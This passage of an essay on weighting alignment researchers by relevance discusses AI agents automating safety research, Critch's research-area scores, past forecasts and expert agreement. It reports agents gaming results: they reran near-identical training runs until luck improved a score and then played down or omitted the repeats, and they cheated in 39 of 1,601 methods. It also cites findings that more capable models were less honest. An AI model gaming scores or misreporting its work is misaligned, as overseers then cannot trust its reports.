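| How experiments (E) and theory (T) combine | 300 and 10 | 155 and 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: (E + T)/2 | 155 | 155 |
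| Complements: √(E × T) | 55 | 155 |
| Strict complements: the smaller of E and T | 10 | 155 |

In the last row, every experimenter needs a theorist to work with, so 290 of the 300 have nothing useful to do.

Under the square-root rule, one more theorist raises the output by about 2.7 and one more experimenter by only 0.09, but if all 300 experimenters left, the output would fall to zero. No single relevance weight for experiments can reflect both effects. A funder choosing whom to hire next needs to know the effect of adding one person, while someone judging what the field has achieved needs to know the effect of the whole group.

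Nobody has measured how much theory and experiments depend on each other in alignment, so the square root is only an illustration. But anyone who quotes a total has to assume some rule for combining the two, and simple addition gives the highest total when a field has much more of one than the other.

### AI agents that fix measurable failures

AI agents make the choice of rule more important, because they are much better at some parts of the work than at others. For each of ten measurable failures, such as sycophancy, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on it:

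1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety benchmarks.
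5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards even progress across the benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 30%, while a method that closes 50% of both scores 50%. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions was disqualified, whatever its safety score.

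The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

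The comparison favoured the agents, which made about 150 attempts at each failure, while the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods on a scale people can't match, not as a direct comparison.

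The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea. But they relied heavily on people. They had read the human literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one existing approach. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Someone who builds a varied set of tests may therefore have a much higher q than before, because agents can now do so much with them.

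Measuring how much the agents raise the productivity of the people who direct them is more useful than counting the agents as researchers. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, cost $960 for 48 hours, less than the $1,200 that one person earned for eight hours at the study's rate. If each agent counted as a researcher, anyone could add five to the headcount by spending another $960.

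A smaller experiment suggests AI agents could greatly raise the effective number of researchers for some work on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Still, if one agent can do most of this job in a few days, the number of people a company employs to do it will soon be a poor measure of how much gets done.

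### Research without a score to improve

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on a wider range of tasks, taken from its own work, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

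*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round that included newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

A model that mistakes a faulty setup for a key finding is bad at recognising a worthwhile result, which is one of Shockley's eight abilities. If those abilities multiply, weakness in this one can offset a lot of programming skill. In the experiment on the ten failures, the scoring program evaluated results, so the agents didn't have to judge which ones mattered. The setup also made them try again after a mediocre first attempt.

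Even with a score to improve, agents can get stuck when they need a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for 3,000 hours). That is 40 times the 75 GPU-hours needed for 150 half-hour training runs, which is about as many as the agents made for each of the ten failures. After an adjustment for its method's slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. The extra computing power didn't make up for the lack of a published method to adapt.

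A similar pattern appears in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about speeding up the training of an image classifier. Two models improved on their starting point by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered starting the training on smaller images, which is how Fable had beaten the existing record, but neither tried it.

Agents may also cheat when they are stuck. Both models in the test by Owen and Bye repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, then played down or left out the repeats in their reports. Chen and colleagues found cheating, mostly of the same kind, in 39 of the 1,601 methods for the ten failures. Someone has to check for this, so supervising agents uses up some of the time they save.

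Checking research is harder when no benchmark can show whether it is correct. Bowkis and Buhl (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that nobody detects. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. The agents' errors may also look unlike human ones, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. AI reviewers aren't yet a good solution, since models are worse than experienced researchers at judging safety proposals, according to Baig, Joren and Benton.

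### More labour for the part that is easy to measure

For now, AI labour mostly multiplies work that has a clear measure of success, cheap experiments and a literature to build on. How much this reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how relevant that work is. Suppose 40 people work on measurable failures and agents make each of them ten times as productive. With r = 0.3, their contribution to the effective headcount rises from 12 to 120. With r = 0.02, it rises from 0.8 to 8. The gap between two people who hold these values of r therefore grows from about 11 effective researchers to 112.

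This sort of help is poorly suited to the failures that worry the critics. Researchers can't write a benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI labour could therefore increase the amount of safety research while still leaving it further behind capability research.

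It could also make a lopsided field more lopsided. In the example with 300 experimenters and 10 theorists, suppose agents make the experimenters ten times as productive and don't help the theorists at all. The last row shows what happens if 145 experimenters then move to theory and are as good at it as the people already there:

| | Substitutes | Complements | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|
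| Without agents | 155 | 55 | 10 |
| Agents help the 300 experimenters | 1,505 | 173 | 10 |
| Agents help, and 145 people move to theory | 853 | 490 | 155 |

If the two kinds of work are substitutes, everyone should stay with the experiments, where the agents are most useful. But if they are complements, the agents help mainly by freeing people to do what agents can't. Even if the 145 were only a tenth as productive as the existing theorists, the output under the square-root rule would be 195, still somewhat more than the 173 if they stayed where they were.

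## How past judgments about useful research have fared

Relevance weights are judgments of a kind that people have been making for more than a decade, and some of those judgments can now be checked. Researchers predicted where their colleagues would go, which methods developers would use and what kind of AI would arrive, and those predictions can be compared with what happened. Predictions about which work will prevent a catastrophe can't be checked yet, so even someone whose other predictions were excellent has no track record on r. If no catastrophe ever happens, it will still be hard to tell whether a given project prevented one or alignment was easy all along.

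### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, put numbers on his judgments, which few people do. He gave ten research areas marks out of ten for how much they help existential safety, how much someone who cares about it would learn from them, and how neglected they were or would become. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Here are nine of the ten areas:

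| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
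| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. Computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Critch, who scored fairness six times as high as robustness, was scoring something broader than the prevention of catastrophic misalignment. He worried about any AI risk comparable to human extinction, including risks that arise when many AI systems interact with many people and institutions, even if each system does what its owner wants. He also thought that technical research helps mainly by showing that companies can meet demands the public is likely to make of them. If researchers already know how to make a model's decisions fair or understandable, a company can't easily tell regulators that this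 is impossible. Someone else might also give interpretability an 8 in the hope that it will catch a lying model, but that is a different reason from Critch's.

Critch gave agent foundations a low score for helpfulness even though he considered it fundamental. He imagined people carrying out some AI-related operation a million times, which isn't many for a world of billions. To be just 55% sure that none of the million causes a disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because

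0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

That kind of confidence requires a very good understanding of agents and their decisions. But the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful, misaligned decision-making system. He therefore gave the 3 to an arbitrary contribution to the field, but thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful.

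Critch's scores give nearly the opposite result to Nguyen and Barnett's list, which includes agent foundations and leaves out interpretability. In a hypothetical field of 150 interpretability researchers and 8 agent foundations researchers, all equally productive, dividing Critch's scores by ten and using them as relevance weights gives an effective headcount of 122.4, with 120 from interpretability and 2.4 from agent foundations. Nguyen and Barnett's rule gives 8, all from agent foundations. Some of the difference comes from Critch's broader target, but all three had thought about the subject for a long time, and their totals still differ by a factor of about 15.

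### What Christiano disputed

In the comments, Christiano challenged several of the scores. On robustness, he thought Critch was assuming that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Robustness research would then bring the release forward without making the released product any more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies actually decide based on several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150, and the product currently scores 80 and 60. If robustness research adds 10 points of reliability, the company releases it at 90 and 60. Without the research, the company would have worked on speed and released it at 80 and 70, so the research makes the released product more reliable.

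Critch replied that reliability dominates companies' release decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and a study of those decisions could help answer it.

Christiano also thought robustness might be central to the problem. Developers can check during training that a system behaves well, but they need it to keep behaving well afterwards, when conditions have changed. He said many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. If that is right, a score of 1 is far too low.

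Their largest disagreement was about alignment. Critch had written that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety. Christiano answered with the standard argument that very capable systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can control what those systems try to do. He also expected aligned AI to help existing institutions, for example by negotiating agreements, and didn't think computer scientists were the best people to improve those institutions.

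Critch answered that giving everyone their own loyal AI system makes them more powerful but doesn't make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society because outsiders can see that they are fair and beneficial. He thought the most likely kind of fatal failure was one where no individual system is misaligned with its creators or users.

Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual scores came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. More information about the research areas would not resolve a disagreement about those estimates. Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that Critch's high score for accountability seemed to assume the public would make good demands, when regulation often protects established companies from competitors and people who know little about an activity sometimes regulate it badly. So even someone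 who accepts Critch's account of how research helps could give accountability a much lower score.

### Predicting where researchers would go

The helpfulness scores are as hard to check now as they were in 2020. The neglect forecasts are easier, although they have four years left to run. The classification of papers at the main machine learning conferences covers three of the areas fairly well:

| Area | Forecast neglect in 2030 | Safety papers since 2019 |
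|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (counted as alignment training) | 0 | 457 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 657 |
| Agent foundations | 7 | 27 |

Critch correctly predicted a large gap between interpretability, which accounts for 28% of the safety papers, and agent foundations, which accounts for about 1%. Critch expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2, a substantial change that is well on the way to happening. The forecast for agent foundations was easier to get right. Critch thought MIRI's small staff produced about half of the world's progress in the area, and simply assuming that it would stay neglected would have been just as accurate.

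McAleese's forecast of the field's size was also fairly good. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. But he supplied both numbers, and some of the difference may come from organisations that existed in 2022 but that he hadn't yet found.

In 2020, people could only forecast that academia would outgrow the dedicated safety community. Judged by conference papers, it already has, since 84% of the searchable safety papers from 2026 showed no link to that community. It is less clear whether academia also leads in working time. People who predicted the growth could still be wrong about its value, and Leech's own team found less useful academic work than he had hoped.

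### Predicting what AI would be like

In his best-known forecast, from November 2016, Christiano argued that people might build AGI with familiar techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He was answering people who thought useful work had to wait until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and others who thought aligning AI built this way was probably infeasible. In *What just happened?*, Ngo judges that events have vindicated the forecast. He also credits Christiano with arguing for a much more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted.

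Neither view was common at the time. Ngo recalls Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI could be about six years away. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at the company except its co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic to that view.

But Ngo distinguishes Christiano's prediction from his research strategy. Even if developers build AGI without understanding intelligence, aligning it might still require that understanding. Ngo now works on agent foundations for this reason, and he thinks Christiano's way of dividing up the options left it out. So even if Christiano is right about how AGI will be built, that need not be a reason to give theory a low r.

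Predictions about methods were less accurate. Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing three main proposals for scalable oversight. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which combines many systems that imitate people into a more capable one. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Iterated amplification got by far the most attention from researchers, but companies adopted RLHF, which its inventors had seen partly as a first step towards the more ambitious proposals.

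MIRI's bet on mathematical theory is harder to judge because it could mean two things. MIRI lost if it was betting that nobody could get near AGI without a theory of intelligence, but the bet is still open if it was that nobody can align a superintelligence without one. Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Research chosen this way was unlikely to produce a tool for current models, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the choice was bad.

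People who know the theory well disagree about it. A mathematician who had contributed to some of MIRI's early results told Ngo that he loved the subject but didn't think it had much connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said this about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he accepted that some subjects stay messy. A third reader pointed out that only a handful of people had ever tried, so even ten years of modest results wouldn't show that the approach is hopeless.

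Many interpretability researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, so that people could see what a model was doing and why. By 2025 some of them had turned to what the Shallow Review calls pragmatic interpretability. They use lightweight tools, such as probes that detect one particular thing in a model's internal states, and measure progress on test problems that stand in for real safety problems. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The review estimates that 30–60 FTEs work this way, compared with 100–200 on reverse engineering, so most of the field hasn't adopted it.

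How this change affects r depends on who is judging. Soares thought in 2022 that only a very ambitious version of interpretability could help much with the hard problem, so he would presumably give the pragmatic researchers less weight than before. Someone who mainly wants to keep the first automated alignment researchers honest would give the pragmatic researchers more weight, because a simple probe that works next year could be enough. The change suggests that the original hope was too optimistic, at least about how long the work would take.

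The reasons behind a judgment can be easier to check than the judgment itself. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and a co-author rated research areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability. All four of their alignment areas got the top rating for both importance and neglectedness, so those ratings don't help anyone choose between them. But they explained their rating for honesty by saying there was little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and that lying might become a better strategy for them. The MASK study, which Hendrycks helped to write, later found that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest. The problem didn't go away by itself, although honesty research could still turn out to be useless against a superintelligence.

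### Who deserved to be trusted

Ngo's retrospective also covers the people who had to act on such judgments, particularly at Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, first heard MIRI's arguments about AGI in 2007. For years he gave great weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. The organisation made its first AI safety grant in 2015, after prominent scientists had begun to take the risk seriously. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $3.75 million (about 9% of the total) to MIRI. A programme officer said that one reason for not spending more on MIRI was that its research hadn't won much support among AI researchers.

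Ngo thinks this was a bad mistake. MIRI had seen the danger long before the experts, but Open Philanthropy was still letting the experts' opinions guide its grants, in effect setting r by asking people who didn't yet believe in the problem.

Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, objected that MIRI's strategy had been poor. For years MIRI had planned for a small team to build a self-improving AI friendly to humanity, and Dai thought a larger grant might have funded an attempt to build it. Ngo answered that the plan would have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve the theory. Either way, MIRI's early warning didn't depend on having a good solution, so a funder could reasonably have trusted the warning more than the plan.

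Others questioned whether the retrospective shows bad judgment at all. One reader said that alignment researchers had advanced capabilities more than alignment simply because capabilities were much easier to advance, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. Unless another course would have led to a better balance, this reader argued, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. Another reader thought that the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had done better than anyone else's, and she named several promising lines of technical research. Ngo replied that none of these had come out of the language model experiments that this outlook had inspired. He also admits that he has an interest in the outcome, since he now works on agent foundations.

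One successful forecast shouldn't raise anyone's credibility much. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions about AI, and the other half are guessing. A forecaster who gets one question right has a 62% chance of being in the better half, up from 50%. After three correct answers in a row, the chance is 80%. That would be a good reason to listen to their next forecast about AI, but a weaker reason to accept their relevance weights, because setting those may require a different skill.

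A fair comparison also has to include good news. Anyone who took the Bing chatbot's outbursts in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard should take the better behaviour of later chatbots as a sign that it is easier, at least for failures of that sort. Critics who expect serious problems only in much stronger systems can reasonably discount both observations.

### How far experts agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, so they first had to find out how well people agree about it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety projects. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each one, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those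 of the pair who had discussed the same proposals separately:

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%, so for a typical pair of proposals, one researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's. Agreement was clearly above chance only when people were confident after a discussion, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

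The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, many of them on different questions. In each pair, one researcher strongly preferred one proposal, and the estimated agreement with other researchers is 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even this result is only just distinguishable from luck. The other leading models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the best on general tests of AI agents.

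Readers of *TASTE* thought the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers had discussed the proposals before giving their final scores and the models hadn't. When one reader raised this, an author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, much less than a funder would spend on a serious application.

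In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. People disagree about r for much the same reasons, and ten more minutes of discussion probably wouldn't help.

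Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the researchers were right. Suppose every pair has a proposal that really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% is consistent with the researchers being right about 87% of the time (a = 0.87) or wrong about 87% of the time (a = 0.13). Experienced people are unlikely to do that much worse than a coin flip, but their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they have probably read many of the same papers. If they shared a mistaken belief that some method will keep working on stronger models, they would agree with one another and all be wrong, and a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks.

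The test also has little bearing on the main dispute about the headcount. All the proposals were for experiments, in areas such as AI control, model organisms and scalable oversight, so nobody had to decide whether an experiment was worth more than a piece of theory. Soares and Christiano might well agree about which of two control experiments was better designed and still disagree widely about the relevance weight each should get.

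One alternative is to score judgments against something that happened later. *TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they collect citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

C is the total number of citations at time t, so a paper that goes from 20 citations to 80 in a year has a velocity of 60 a year. A model or a person can try to predict how papers will rank, and anyone can check the prediction without asking an expert. But citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, which can be a poor guide to whether it made a catastrophe less likely. The papers that introduced RLHF for language models would rank extremely high, yet Christiano and Habryka still disagree about whether that work did more good than harm.
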